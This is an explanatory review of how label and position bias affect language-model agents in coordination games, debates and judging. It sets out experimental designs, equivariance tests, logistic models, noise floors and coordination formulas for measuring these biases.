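# Position and label bias in multi-agent language-model systems, and how to measure it

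## What label bias and position bias are, and where they enter a group of agents

Label bias and position bias are two ways in which the presentation of a question, rather than its content, can influence a language model's answer. A model with label bias favours an option because of its name, while one with position bias favours an option because of its place in a list or sequence. Researchers first studied both in single models taking multiple-choice tests, where the biases reduce accuracy. In a group, agents that share a bias may agree, collide or change the outcome of a debate for reasons unrelated to the task, and the result can look like coordination.

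In a simple trial, two copies of one model get the same prompt, which lists option A above option B and asks them to choose one without communicating. Each copy earns a point if they choose the same option, and the options have no content beyond their labels. If the model answers A nine times in ten, the copies match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, compared with 0.5 if they chose at random. This can happen without either copy predicting the other's choice. The model may favour the letter A, which is label bias, or whichever option is listed first, which is position bias. Listing B first in both prompts separates the two explanations, because copies with label bias will still mostly match on A, while copies with position bias will mostly match on B. If the rule changes so that the copies earn a point only by choosing differently, the same bias lowers their success rate to 2 × 0.9 × 0.1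 = 0.18.

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of thirteen models play one-round games without messages, telling each copy only that its counterparts ran the same model. The copies found it easier to choose the same action than different ones. Several open-weight models, including Gemma 3 12B, scored above the game-theoretic baseline when they had to match. When they had to differ, they scored below −0.5, on a scale where 0 is the baseline and −1 is the worst joint outcome. Sinishaw and colleagues attribute this to identical reasoning, which leads two copies to the same action. A shared preference for a particular label or list position would produce the same pattern, so they also rotated the action labels between trials.

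### Label, position and content

Label bias is a preference for an option, answer or agent because of its name (A, B, Player 1, Leader). Position bias is a preference that depends on where something appears in a list or when it comes in a sequence. In both cases, content is held fixed. A content preference depends on an option's meaning or payoff, regardless of its name or position.

*Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?* (Herr, Acero and colleagues, 2024) tested models that are now old, but one of its examples shows how easy it is to confuse the three. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together. Either can safely catch a hare alone, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. The prompt called the actions only A and B. When B meant the hare, a model argued for B as the safer choice. When B meant the stag, it argued for B again, partly because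 the stag had the highest payoff. Each argument is plausible by itself, but together they show a bias towards either the letter B or the second line, and the example isn't enough to tell which.

Herr and colleagues therefore also listed B before A. When GPT-3.5 answered without written reasoning, it chose A in 67 per cent of Stag Hunt runs with A listed first, and B in every run with B listed first. This is mostly a position bias towards the first-listed action, with some label bias towards B. GPT-4o chose the second-listed action in about three-quarters of runs under either order.

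An agent can give the same letter every time without choosing the same option. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers A under every ordering of the options, so the option it picks changes with the ordering. The formal tests build on this distinction.

A content preference is not an error. An agent that hunts the stag because it has the highest payoff, wherever the prompt lists it, is responding to the game's incentives. Even when payoffs are equal, two agents that both choose "main entrance" over "room 14" as a meeting place are using meaning as people do. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) similarly uses "bias" to mean a statistical preference, without implying faulty reasoning. Label bias need not be a fault in the agent either. In the opening trial, picking A is about the best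 anyone could do, and the mistake would be an observer's, in attributing the match to cleverer reasoning.

### Agents, copies and games

*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent in the usual way, as an autonomous system built on a language model that uses reasoning, planning, memory and tools to turn inputs into actions. Many experiments on coordination use something much simpler, a model that receives a prompt and returns a choice. The prompt is all the text the model receives, including the rules, the list of options and any record of earlier rounds. Copies are separate instances of one model that share no memory.

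Copies can still give different answers, because a program draws each piece of text at random from the probabilities that the model computes. The sampling temperature sets how random the draw is, and at temperature 0 the program always takes the most likely piece. A model that answers A 60% of the time at temperature 1 answers A about 64% of the time at 0.7, the setting Sinishaw and colleagues used for most of their two-player games, and every time at 0. Two copies of a slightly biased model can therefore give the same answer every time at temperature 0.

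Players gain by choosing the same option in a coordination game and different options in an anti-coordination game, such as one where two robots should search separate rooms.

A focal point is an option that players choose without communicating because it stands out to all of them. The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with two players who must name the same number between 1 and 100. Only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs of answers win, yet people often converge on 1, 50 or 100. The letter A in the opening trial is also a focal point, but it works only while both players see the same labels on the same options.

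In multi-agent debate, several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own before a vote or a verdict. Some versions add a judge that manages the exchange and decides the outcome. Motger and colleagues reviewed 141 studies and found that most designs had every agent read every other agent's answer word for word and then vote, a choice made more by convention than by comparing alternatives. In these designs, every agent therefore sees the order and names the designer gives the answers.

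### Eight routes into a group

A single model taking a test meets only the first two of these routes.

- The names of options. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, used a game in which one player sees an animal and can either signal it with a lamp, for free, or pay to remove a wall so that the partner sees it too. They renamed the signals from "light on" and "light off" to "red light" and "blue light" and left the payoffs alone. GPT models then removed the wall more often, and two smaller models less often.

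- The order of options. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Claude gave 29,580 answers to escalation scenarios with five options in random order. It chose the first place 22.1 per cent of the time, where indifference to order would give 20. The effect is small, and far too regular for chance. Weak models can go much further. In *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), the weakest of several models that had to choose among answers about a video picked, on one benchmark, by place in the list instead of by what the video showed.

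- The names or numbers of players. In the game called Battle of the Sexes both players want to match, but one earns more if they meet on A and the other if they meet on B. Agents that keep meeting on A may favour the letter, or may be deferring to Player 1. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes a second version with the payoffs exchanged, so that A favours the other player.

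- The order in which an agent reads its peers' answers. A debater that revises after reading three colleagues has read one of them first and one last.

- The order of speaking. The first speaker has nothing to respond to, and the last has read everyone. Speaking order thus changes what an agent knows as well as where its answer stands.

- Identity tags, the text that tells an agent who wrote an answer, such as "your previous answer" or "another agent". Evidence on a related kind of tag comes from *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), in which judges compared two summaries by the same language model. One carried a label crediting it to a language model, the other a label crediting it to a traditional machine-learning system. Once the judges could see the labels, between 29 and 51 per cent of their probability moved towards the verdict the labels favoured, depending on the judge, and none moved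 the other way.

- The judge's view of the two sides. A judge reads one case first and knows each side by some name. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 908 order-biased pairs of verdicts on summaries. In 794 of them it chose whichever summary came second, both before and after the swap. DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced 142 such pairs and had almost no overall lean.

- The history held in memory. In a naming game, pairs of agents repeatedly choose a name for something and score when they match, and each agent's prompt carries a record of recent rounds. A name with a slight head start appears more often in those records, and so returns to the agents as evidence. History can also fail to separate agents that need separating. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, had two copies collect balls, where a ball counted only if exactly one of them reached for it. After each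 collision both copies revised in the same way and collided again.

These routes often overlap. A debater called "Agent 1" usually also speaks first and appears at the top of every agent's list, so an advantage for Agent 1 could come from its name, the speaking order or its position in the list.

### The finding in single models

In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models on three multiple-choice benchmarks and moved all the correct answers to the same letter. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, llama-30B's accuracy rose from 53.1 to 68.2 per cent when all the correct answers were at A and fell to 41.2 per cent when they were all at D.

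To separate the effect of the letters from that of position, the researchers ran one test with the letters scrambled, so that B might label the first option, and another with no letters. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, scrambling barely changed the unevenness across options (the standard deviation went from 5.5 to 5.1), while removing the letters cut it to 1.0. They concluded that the letters were the main cause and that position effects were real but irregular. However, removing the letters also changes the task, because the model must then write out or score a whole answer, and this change may account for some of the drop.

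The same ambiguity arose in tests where a model judges two answers. Earlier work had found that GPT-4 favoured the response of "Assistant 1", and Zheng and colleagues pointed out that nobody knew whether the name or the first position caused this.

Much of the position bias in judging has since disappeared. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, measured how much more often verdicts changed when two answers were swapped than when the same prompt was repeated. The excess was 37 and 21 verdicts in 100 for two judges from 2024, and at most 6 for five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. But all eight typed decision models they tested showed a position bias. These models return only a probability for each allowed answer, and are cheap substitutes for judges that write text. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in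 *Who Judges Matters*, found that 55.4 per cent of verdict pairs from panels of older open-weight judges reversed when the order was swapped.

Exam results have improved similarly. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct answer through options A to D, changing its letter and position together. The gap between the best and worst placement reached 56.9 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B. For GPT-5.2, it was between 2.2 and 8.1 points in English but reached 20.8 in Chinese. Step-by-step reasoning generally narrowed the gap.

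However, exams can understate a model's bias, because when the model knows the answer, the content determines its choice and bias has little effect. Across 41 open-weight checkpoints, Ok and colleagues found that the answers that changed with the order of the options were concentrated among questions where the model's top two options had been close in probability.

Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, went further by showing models only the four answer options from a Ukrainian examination for judges, without the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the last option 42 per cent of the time and the first 8 per cent. It avoided the first option almost as much when Cyrillic letters or digits replaced the Latin letters, so position mattered more than label for this model. Zheng and colleagues had found the reverse for most of their models. GPT-5.6 spread its choices almost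 evenly across the four positions, but it picked the right option about half the time, so the content of the options was still guiding many of its answers.

Reasoning also helps less when there is no right answer. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), step-by-step reasoning strengthened the position bias of three small models and reversed and enlarged that of a fourth. Aharon and colleagues read the long deliberations of GPT-oss-120B in games without communication and found that they often ended by choosing the first option of a shuffled list. A choice between the bare labels A and B is the extreme case, because the options have no content to compare. A model's near-zero position bias as a judge is therefore weak evidence about how its copies will behave in such a game.

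### The price of shuffling

The natural remedy is to shuffle the options. Sinishaw and colleagues rotated the labels to keep a preference for the first-listed option from being mistaken for coordination. This works only if the two copies see different rotations. If both see the same rotation, two copies that always choose the first option still land on the same action. The experimenter therefore has to shuffle separately for each copy, which means the copies read different prompts.

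Many of these experiments test what interchangeable agents can do, so a difference between the agents' prompts is a serious problem. Yuan and colleagues proved that agents drawing independently from one distribution can make the same choice every time, but two such agents choosing between two options can pick different ones at most half the time. This limit holds only if nothing in the prompts distinguishes the agents.

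Suppose two copies of a model must choose different options from a list of two, and both always choose the first one listed. If their lists are identical, they never succeed. If each list is shuffled separately, they succeed in half the trials, when the lists happen to be in opposite orders, but the shuffle produces the split. Calling one agent Leader and the other Follower creates the same problem more obviously. Whether a random difference between prompts invalidates the experiment depends on the kind of symmetry the experiment requires. With identical prompts, a shared bias can be mistaken for coordination. Different prompts can prevent that, but only by giving the agents a difference they were not supposed to have.

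## How to measure the two biases in one agent's choices

An agent's choices are free of label and position bias if they satisfy a condition called equivariance. Write x for the prompt, a for the name the agent gives as its answer, and s for a change that renames or reorders the options. For every a and every s,

P(s(a) | s(x)) = P(a | x).

Suppose a prompt calls the stag option A, and the agent answers A 70 per cent of the time. If the agent has neither bias, it will answer B 70 per cent of the time when a new prompt calls the stag B. It will still answer A 70 per cent of the time when the prompt keeps the original names but moves the stag from first place to second. Label bias changes how often the agent chooses the stag under some renaming, and position bias does so under some reordering. A preference for the content of an option causes neither change.

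*Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) treats two descriptions as the same game if a one-to-one renaming of each player's actions turns one into the other with every payoff unchanged. The share of repeated queries in which a model picks an action is an estimate of P.

An agent can pass this test by ignoring the game. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues compared three models' choices under a business story and a story about friends, using rates they read off the published charts of an older experiment. GPT-3.5 changed its behaviour least, mainly because it seldom cooperated under either story. Under the business story, it cooperated in only 19 per cent of runs even in a game where cooperating gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. A test of equivariance therefore needs a second test that changes the payoffs and checks that the agent's choices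 change accordingly.

Suppose a prompt lists the bare labels A and then B, with nothing else to tell the options apart. Exchanging the names gives B and then A, and reversing that list restores the original prompt. An agent that satisfies the equation for both changes must therefore choose A and B equally often. Two copies of it match half the time, so copies with identical prompts can match more often only if they have a label or position bias.

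### Crossing content, label and position

The experimenter has to vary each option's content, name and position independently. With two options, X and Y, and two names, A and B, this takes four prompts. The cells below give the share of trials in which an invented agent chooses X.

| | X comes first | X comes second |
|---|---|---|
| X has the name A | 80% | 60% |
| X has the name B | 40% | 20% |

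The label effect is the average of the top row minus the average of the bottom row, 70 − 30 = 40 points. The position effect is the average of the left column minus the average of the right column, 60 − 40 = 20 points. The average of all four cells is 50 per cent, so someone who looked only at how often the agent chose X would find no bias.

Suppose the prompt always lists A first. X is then either labelled A and listed first, or labelled B and listed second, so only the 80 and 20 per cent cells remain. The 60-point difference between them could come from the label, the position or any mixture of the two, and more trials would not show which.

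A logistic model handles the same data with one term for each influence. If p is the probability of choosing X,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = c + l·L + f·F,

where L is ½ when X has the name A and −½ when it has the name B, and F is ½ when X comes first and −½ when it comes second. The constant c measures the content preference, l the label bias and f the position bias. In the example c = 0, l = 1.79 and f = 0.98. Put another way, the name A multiplies the odds of choosing X by 6, and first place multiplies them by 2.67. *What Gets Cited* (2026) codes position in this centred way in a study of which of two sources a model cites first.

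The logistic form matters when the content preference is strong. If c rises to 3 while l and f stay the same, content alone would lead the agent to choose X about 95 per cent of the time. The label effect then shrinks from 40 percentage points to about 10, even though the model's bias has not changed, because the rate of choosing X is already close to 100 per cent. Exams understate bias in the same way when the model strongly prefers the correct answer.

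Real data may need a fourth term, L·F, for agents whose response to a label depends on its position. This term is zero in the example.

Designs that tie label to position are still common. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a main experiment in which the actions were always labelled A and B and listed in that order, the payoff lines also had a fixed order, and no rerun swapped any of these. The exam tests by Li and colleagues have the same problem, so the gaps they measured combine both biases. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) used a similar design and acknowledges that it cannot separate the two biases.

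Cyclic rotation, the usual procedure with more than two options, has the same flaw if the letters stay in order. For four options it uses the orders 1234, 4123, 3412 and 2341. Each option appears in each position once, but always with that position's letter. Rotation also leaves the relative order unbalanced, since option 1 comes before option 2 in three of the four lists. Combining every lettering with every order would take 24 × 24 = 576 prompts. Combining only the four rotations of the letters with the four rotations of the order takes 16 prompts and puts each option under each letter in each position exactly once, which is enough to estimate the average effects of label and position.

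Another approach, used in *Maya a1* (2026), is to give a decision model several options with identical descriptions and assign the letters to positions at random. Any preference for a position is then position bias, and any preference for a letter is label bias. In that study, training on shuffled options had removed most of the order effects on realistic questions, but a position preference remained when the descriptions were identical. Changing the architecture removed the position preference but not the letter preference.

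Repeating the test with different labels is a partial check for label bias. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) repeats its experiments with seven pairs of labels, including A and B, 1 and 2, X and Y, and two symbols. An effect that appears with all seven pairs is unlikely to depend on a particular label. But six of the pairs have a conventional order, so a general preference for the label that usually comes first could still produce the effect in most of them. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (Liu, Liu and He, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were especially prone to label bias when the labels suggested numbers or a sequence.

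Many game experiments randomise labels and order instead of crossing them. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* randomly drew one of six letter pairs for each trial, such as J and F or Q and X, and a new order for the options in each round. Randomising keeps a bias from shifting the average cooperation rate, but the average alone gives no estimate of the bias. To estimate it, the experimenter has to record the labels and order in every trial and fit the terms above.

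### The 2024 study of two-player games

Herr and colleagues ran the best-known early test of these biases in games. They used the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma, without naming either game in the prompts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. They crossed two orders of the labels A and B, two assignments of payoffs to labels, and four combinations of instructions about whether each player cared about its own gain or the common gain. They ran each of the 16 set-ups 100 times for GPT-3.5, GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B, with and without written reasoning.

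They tested the effect of order with Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a table at least as lopsided as the observed one if order and choice were unrelated. This test cannot detect a pure label bias, because a model that always answers A makes the same choices under both orders.

Their published rates do reveal label effects, which they did not report. Because each label carried each payoff equally often, the position effect is the rate of choosing A when A comes first minus the rate when B comes first. The label effect is the sum of the two rates minus 100. For the Stag Hunt without written reasoning this gives:

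| Model | Chose A, with A first | Chose A, with B first | Effect of the name A | Effect of first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 67.1% | 0.0% | −33 points | +67 points |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 25.5% | 45.6% | −29 points | −20 points |
| GPT-4o | 25.0% | 73.9% | −1 point | −49 points |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.9% | 50.0% | +50 points | +50 points |

Herr and colleagues correctly described GPT-4-Turbo as much less affected by position than GPT-3.5, but labels affected GPT-4-Turbo more than position did. Only GPT-4o's bias was almost entirely a position bias.

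The averages can mislead, as the results for Llama-3-8B show. The breakdown by instruction implies that the model answered A under either order when told to favour its own gain, and chose whichever label came first when told to favour the common gain. It therefore had a pure label bias under the first instruction and a pure position bias under the second, and ignored the payoffs under both.

Written reasoning reduced GPT-3.5's position effect in the Stag Hunt from 67 points to 17 and GPT-4o's from −49 to −30. It barely changed GPT-4-Turbo's and reversed Llama's, which became −21. When a set-up worked against a model's biases, performance fell by an average of 16 to 34 per cent, depending on the model and game. These drops also reflect the models' responses to the instructions and their biases towards particular payoffs, so they don't measure label and position bias alone.

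### What each summary number detects

Researchers usually report one number instead of a fitted model, and the common choices answer different questions.

The chi-squared test checks whether an agent spreads its choices evenly. It adds up (observed − expected)² / expected over the options. In 100 trials spread evenly over the four cells of the invented example, the agent chooses A 70 times, the first option 60 times and X 50 times. The statistic is 16 for the letters (p < 0.001), 4 for the positions (p = 0.046) and 0 for the contents. The test therefore works well in a crossed design when applied separately to letters and positions. In an uncrossed design, an uneven split may come from the content. The test also misses preferences that cancel out, as when an agent favours A in one game and B in another.

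The flip rate is the share of questions on which the agent chooses different content when the options are reordered. It detects biases that cancel out when choices are totaled across questions, but it doesn't show their direction. If the letters stay in order while the content is swapped, the flip rate also combines the effects of label bias and position bias.

The flip rate is an insensitive measure of position bias because random sampling also causes flips. Let p be the probability of choosing X in one order and q the probability in the other. Two independent answers, one per order, disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two independent answers to the same prompt disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) in the first order and 2q(1 − q) in the second. The first expression exceeds the average of the other two by (p − q)². In the top row of the example, where p = 0.8 and q = 0.6, swapping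 the order produces 44 per cent flips and repeating the prompts produces 40 per cent on average, so a position effect of 20 points adds only 4 points to the flip rate. For an agent that samples its choices, directly comparing the two rates of choosing X is far more sensitive.

The third common number is the spread of a score across rotations, either as a standard deviation or as the gap between the best and worst arrangement. Sinishaw and colleagues report such a spread in their coordination benchmark under the name label_bias. Ok and colleagues worked out what it contains. They take the share of all answers that land on each letter, and compute the standard deviation of those shares. If every option appears equally often in every place, a question whose answer never changes contributes evenly to all the letters. Only the changing answers can make the shares uneven, so

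spread = flip rate × skew,

where the skew is the standard deviation of the letter shares among the questions that flip.

Two agents can have the same spread even if one flips far more often than the other. Suppose one agent flips on 10 per cent of four-option questions and always answers A on those. Another flips on half the questions, and on those it answers A 40 per cent of the time and each other letter 20 per cent of the time. Both agents give 32.5 per cent of all their answers as A and 22.5 per cent as each of the other letters, so both have a spread of 0.043.

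Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, measured spread as the standard deviation of accuracy across the possible positions of the correct answer. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B for written reasoning on the MMLU exam, the spread fell from 5.56 to 0.81, but the flip rate only fell from 54.7 to 53.3 per cent. More than half the answers still depended on the order of the options, though they no longer favoured the same positions.

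A spread from a single ordering can also arise without bias. Hanna and Feng tested a method that scores each option alone, so position cannot matter, and accuracy still varied with the place of the correct answer. Part of the cause was options such as "all of the above", which make no sense in isolation. Such an option was the correct answer to 41 questions, and it was at D in 37 of them. Without those questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy at D rose from 77.4 to 82.6 per cent.

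Cyclic rotation can also underestimate instability. Ok and colleagues note that the flip rate over K rotations cannot exceed the rate over all K! orders. With four options, for example, an answer that stays the same under all four rotations may still change under one of the other twenty orders.

### The noise floor

Because an agent's choice can flip by chance, an experimenter should also repeat each prompt unchanged. The rate at which these repeats disagree is the noise floor, and only disagreement above it is evidence of bias. Both arrangements need repeating. In the example, repeats of the prompt with A second disagree 48 per cent of the time, more than the 44 per cent that the swap produces, so using that prompt alone as the floor would hide the position bias.

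In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for ten recent models. The models rated 200 sentences from film reviews on a scale that ran from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), or the other way round. At temperature 0, reversing the scale changed between 8.5 per cent of ratings (GPT-5.4) and 19.5 per cent (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick).

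At temperature 0.7, the researchers also ran the same prompt twice to see how often ratings changed by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed none of its ratings when the prompt was repeated and 10.5 per cent when the scale was reversed. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 4.5 per cent on the repeat and 13 per cent on the reversal, while DeepSeek V4 Flash changed 13 and 14.5 per cent. For six of the ten models, reversal changed more ratings than repetition did on McNemar's test, which compares paired yes-or-no outcomes for the same items. The result is inconclusive for the other four, because a moderate bias adds little to the share of ratings that change.

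These numbers don't separate label bias from position bias, because the digits stayed in order while their meanings reversed. Every rating except the neutral 3 therefore changed both its number and its place. The reversed scale also goes against the convention that five stars is good, which may explain some of the flips.

Repeats are still needed at temperature 0, because the software that serves a model can introduce variation. *Exact on Paper* (2026) compared three restarts of the same system and found that pairs of runs differed on 0.74 to 1.83 per cent of items. A noise floor estimated from a single pair could therefore be too low by more than half, and the paper recommends at least three repeats.

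### Separate probes on agents that play games

In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) applied renaming and reordering separately to agents playing five small games with hidden information, including two simplified forms of poker. The agents ran on three models from 2024: Qwen2.5-14B, OLMo-2-13B and Mistral-Nemo. For each decision, the researchers measured the total variation distance between the agent's choice probabilities under the original prompt and those under the changed prompt. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

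Kingston and colleagues reversed the list of actions. On their measure, an agent that always took the first option would have scored 1, and an agent that chose by action would have scored 0. The three models scored 0.21, 0.27 and 0.19, against a noise floor of 0.01 or less. After the reversal, Qwen chose the same action at 82 per cent of decision points and the same list position at 13 per cent. The figures were 71 and 16 per cent for OLMo, and 87 and 2 per cent for Mistral.

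In the remaining choices, the model picked neither the same option nor the same place after the list was reversed. In Liar's Dice, where the list of possible bids is long, this happened at 76 per cent of decision points for OLMo and 90 per cent for Mistral. The order clearly affected these choices, but not because the models preferred a particular place, so a regression with a single position term would describe the effect badly.

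Kingston and colleagues interpret the overall pattern as evidence of label preference in most of the games. Reordering alone cannot establish that, because an action's name and its meaning move together. In one poker game, Mistral chose the same action at all 177 decision points that the test compared, under either order, which could reflect a preference for the word or for the move. The separate renaming probe distinguishes the two, and renaming did shift the models' choices, by up to 0.21, 0.38 and 0.19 in four of the games.

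*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports a clearer case. Its models put too much probability on the action called A. When the researchers switched the order of the actions, the extra probability stayed with the letter, so they called it a letter bias. Stating the model's belief about its opponent in the prompt removed much of the bias. Neither study rules out a bias that appears only once an agent has a history of earlier rounds.

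### How many trials, and trials of what

A choice rate p measured over n trials has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is largest at p = 0.5. A label or position effect is the difference between the choice rates in two halves of the data, so its standard error is twice as large for the same total number of trials.

| Independent trials in total | Standard error of one rate | Standard error of a label or position effect |
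|---|---|---|
| 12 | 14.4 points | 28.9 points |
| 30 | 9.1 points | 18.3 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 10.0 points |

A 95 per cent interval extends about two standard errors either way. With 12 trials, even the 40-point label effect in the example is indistinguishable from zero. With 30 trials, the label effect is just detectable, but the 20-point position effect is not. With 100 trials, the position effect is right at the threshold of detection, and detecting an effect of that size four times in five takes about 200 trials. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the same worst-case standard error of 9.1 points for its tests with 30 games.

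A small sample also inflates the measured gap between the best and worst arrangements. If an agent has no bias and a true rate of 50 per cent, the expected gap across four arrangements of 100 trials each is still about 10 percentage points.

All these figures assume independent trials, but repeated runs of one prompt are often not independent. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), 82.7 per cent of item-model pairs gave the same answer in all 33 draws, across both orders of the options. More draws from those pairs would have added almost no information. The average preference for the first option was only 2.1 points.

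The unit of analysis depends on the claim. Each sampled answer is a separate observation if the claim is about one fixed prompt, but if it is about how a model behaves in games generally, the unit is the game, and repeats within a game add much less information than new games would. With m repeats per game and a correlation r between choices in the same game, n choices give about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. For example, 300 choices from ten games with 30 repeats each and a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to about 12 independent choices.

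The study by Herr and colleagues probably has this problem, because it analysed the model's most likely answer, which barely varies between runs. Each rate in the table above pools eight set-ups, and six of the eight rates lie within about one percentage point of a multiple of 12.5 per cent, as they would if the model gave one fixed answer in each set-up. If it did, the 800 runs behind such a rate amount to only about eight independent observations. The biases are large enough to be believable despite this, but the extremely small p-values shouldn't be trusted.

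Repeated answers to the same scenario or question are not independent, and there are standard ways to account for this. *What Gets Cited* adds random effects for each scenario and for each combination of scenario and order, so that repeated runs are not counted as new evidence. Hanna and Feng resampled whole questions rather than single answers to compute their confidence intervals. When agents read one another's messages, the unit of analysis is the whole episode, because one early choice can influence all the later ones.

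### Sampled choices and stated probabilities

An experimenter can estimate P by sampling many answers, by reading the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, or by asking the agent to write down its probabilities. These methods can give different estimates.

Sampling measures what the agent actually does, but it takes many calls. At temperature 0, a preference of 51 to 49 looks the same as certainty. Kingston and colleagues counted the combinations of model, game and opponent in which the action never responded to the state of the game. They found 16 out of 46 at temperature 0 and 5 out of 50 at 0.2. In one of the poker games, this small amount of randomness changed OLMo's action from never responding to always responding, and so changed the conclusion about the agent.

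Reading the model's internal probabilities avoids sampling noise and takes one call per prompt. But these probabilities usually cover only the first token of the answer, and if the model would have written a full sentence, its final choice may differ from the one they favor. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites earlier work in which, when the two methods disagreed, written answers changed less than first-token probabilities when the options were reordered.

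Stated probabilities allow a direct check of the equivariance equation. Nie and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to write out a mixed strategy (a probability for each action) for both players of a game given only as a payoff table. After training, rearranging the actions rearranged the stated probabilities to match, with an error below 0.06.

An agent's stated probabilities may differ from its behaviour. Sinishaw and colleagues ask each agent to give a probability for every action and to name the one it intends to take. If two copies both report 50 per cent for A and 50 per cent for B, a score computed from those reports gives them an even chance of matching. But if both name A as their intended action every time, they would match in every trial.

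## How a shared bias changes coordination between copies of a model

Once an experimenter knows how often one agent chooses each option, two formulas give the chance that a group of its copies will all agree or all differ. Let N copies choose independently among K options, and let p_k be the probability that a copy chooses option k. All N copies choose option k with probability p_k^N, and they match if this happens for any option, so

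P(all match) = p_1^N + p_2^N + … + p_K^N.

To differ, the copies must choose N different options. They can share out any particular set of N options in N! ways, and each way has a probability equal to the product of those options' probabilities. Adding up over all the possible sets gives

P(all differ) = N! × e_N(p),

where e_N(p) is the sum of those products, known as the elementary symmetric polynomial of degree N.

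In the opening trial, two copies each choose A with probability 0.9, so e_2(p) is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The copies differ with probability 2 × 0.09 = 0.18 and match with probability 0.82.

For two copies, the first formula can also take the form

P(match) = 1/K + the sum over k of (p_k − 1/K)².

Any departure from an even choice makes copies more likely to match, but the increase is proportional only to the square of the departure. Copies that choose A 60 per cent of the time match in 52 per cent of trials, a difference from 50 per cent that few experiments could detect. Copies that choose A 70 per cent of the time match in 58 per cent of trials.

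The effect is larger in bigger groups. Three copies that choose among three options with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 all pick the same option 51 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for unbiased copies. All three pick different options 5 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for unbiased copies.

Yuan and colleagues prove a general limit on the probability that N copies of a model all choose different options from a set of K. The probability is highest when each copy is equally likely to choose any option, and it is then (1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K)…(1 − (N − 1)/K). Changing the model, shared prompt or temperature cannot raise the probability above this limit. For two copies, the limit is one half with two options and seven eighths with eight.

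If two agents have different distributions, p and q, they match with probability p_1q_1 + … + p_Kq_K. If one model chooses A 90 per cent of the time and another chooses B 90 per cent of the time, they match in only 18 per cent of trials, so a bias helps agents match only if they share it.

### The coordination index

The coordination index estimates the chance of matching from a sample of answers. If n answers include m_j answers for option j, then

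CI = the sum over j of m_j(m_j − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

The coordination index (CI) is the share of all pairs of answers that agree. With 27 answers for A and 3 for B, CI is (27 × 26 + 3 × 2) / (30 × 29) = 0.81. The normalised coordination index (NCI) is CI multiplied by the number of options. Its expected value is 1 when agents choose evenly at random, and it equals the number of options when every answer is the same.

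The index measures only how concentrated the answers are, so a shared bias and a correct prediction of the partner's choice can produce the same value.

### Thirteen models in one-round games

Sinishaw and colleagues tested thirteen models. Two of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, run on their developers' servers, and the other eleven are open-weight models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. The two-player part of the study has seven types of game with two to ten actions, and three more types as controls. The researchers ran each two-player game 12 to 30 times and each team game 8 or 9 times, about 53,000 runs in all.

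Their score compares the joint payoff a with a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies that no player can improve on by changing only its own. If E is the joint payoff in the worst symmetric equilibrium, O the best joint payoff in the table and W the worst, then

score = (a − E) / (O − E) if a is at least E, and (a − E) / (E − W) if it is lower.

In a two-option game that gives each player 1 point for matching and 0 otherwise, the worst equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, which makes them match half the time. Copies of a model that each pick the same option with probability 0.9 match 82 per cent of the time. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and always matching scores 1, they score (0.82 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = +0.64 without reasoning about each other. If the game rewards differing instead, the same bias scores −0.64.

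The same bias moves the score further from zero when there are more options. If the copies choose one of ten options 90 per cent of the time and spread their other choices evenly over the remaining nine, they score +0.79 in the matching game and −0.79 in the splitting game.

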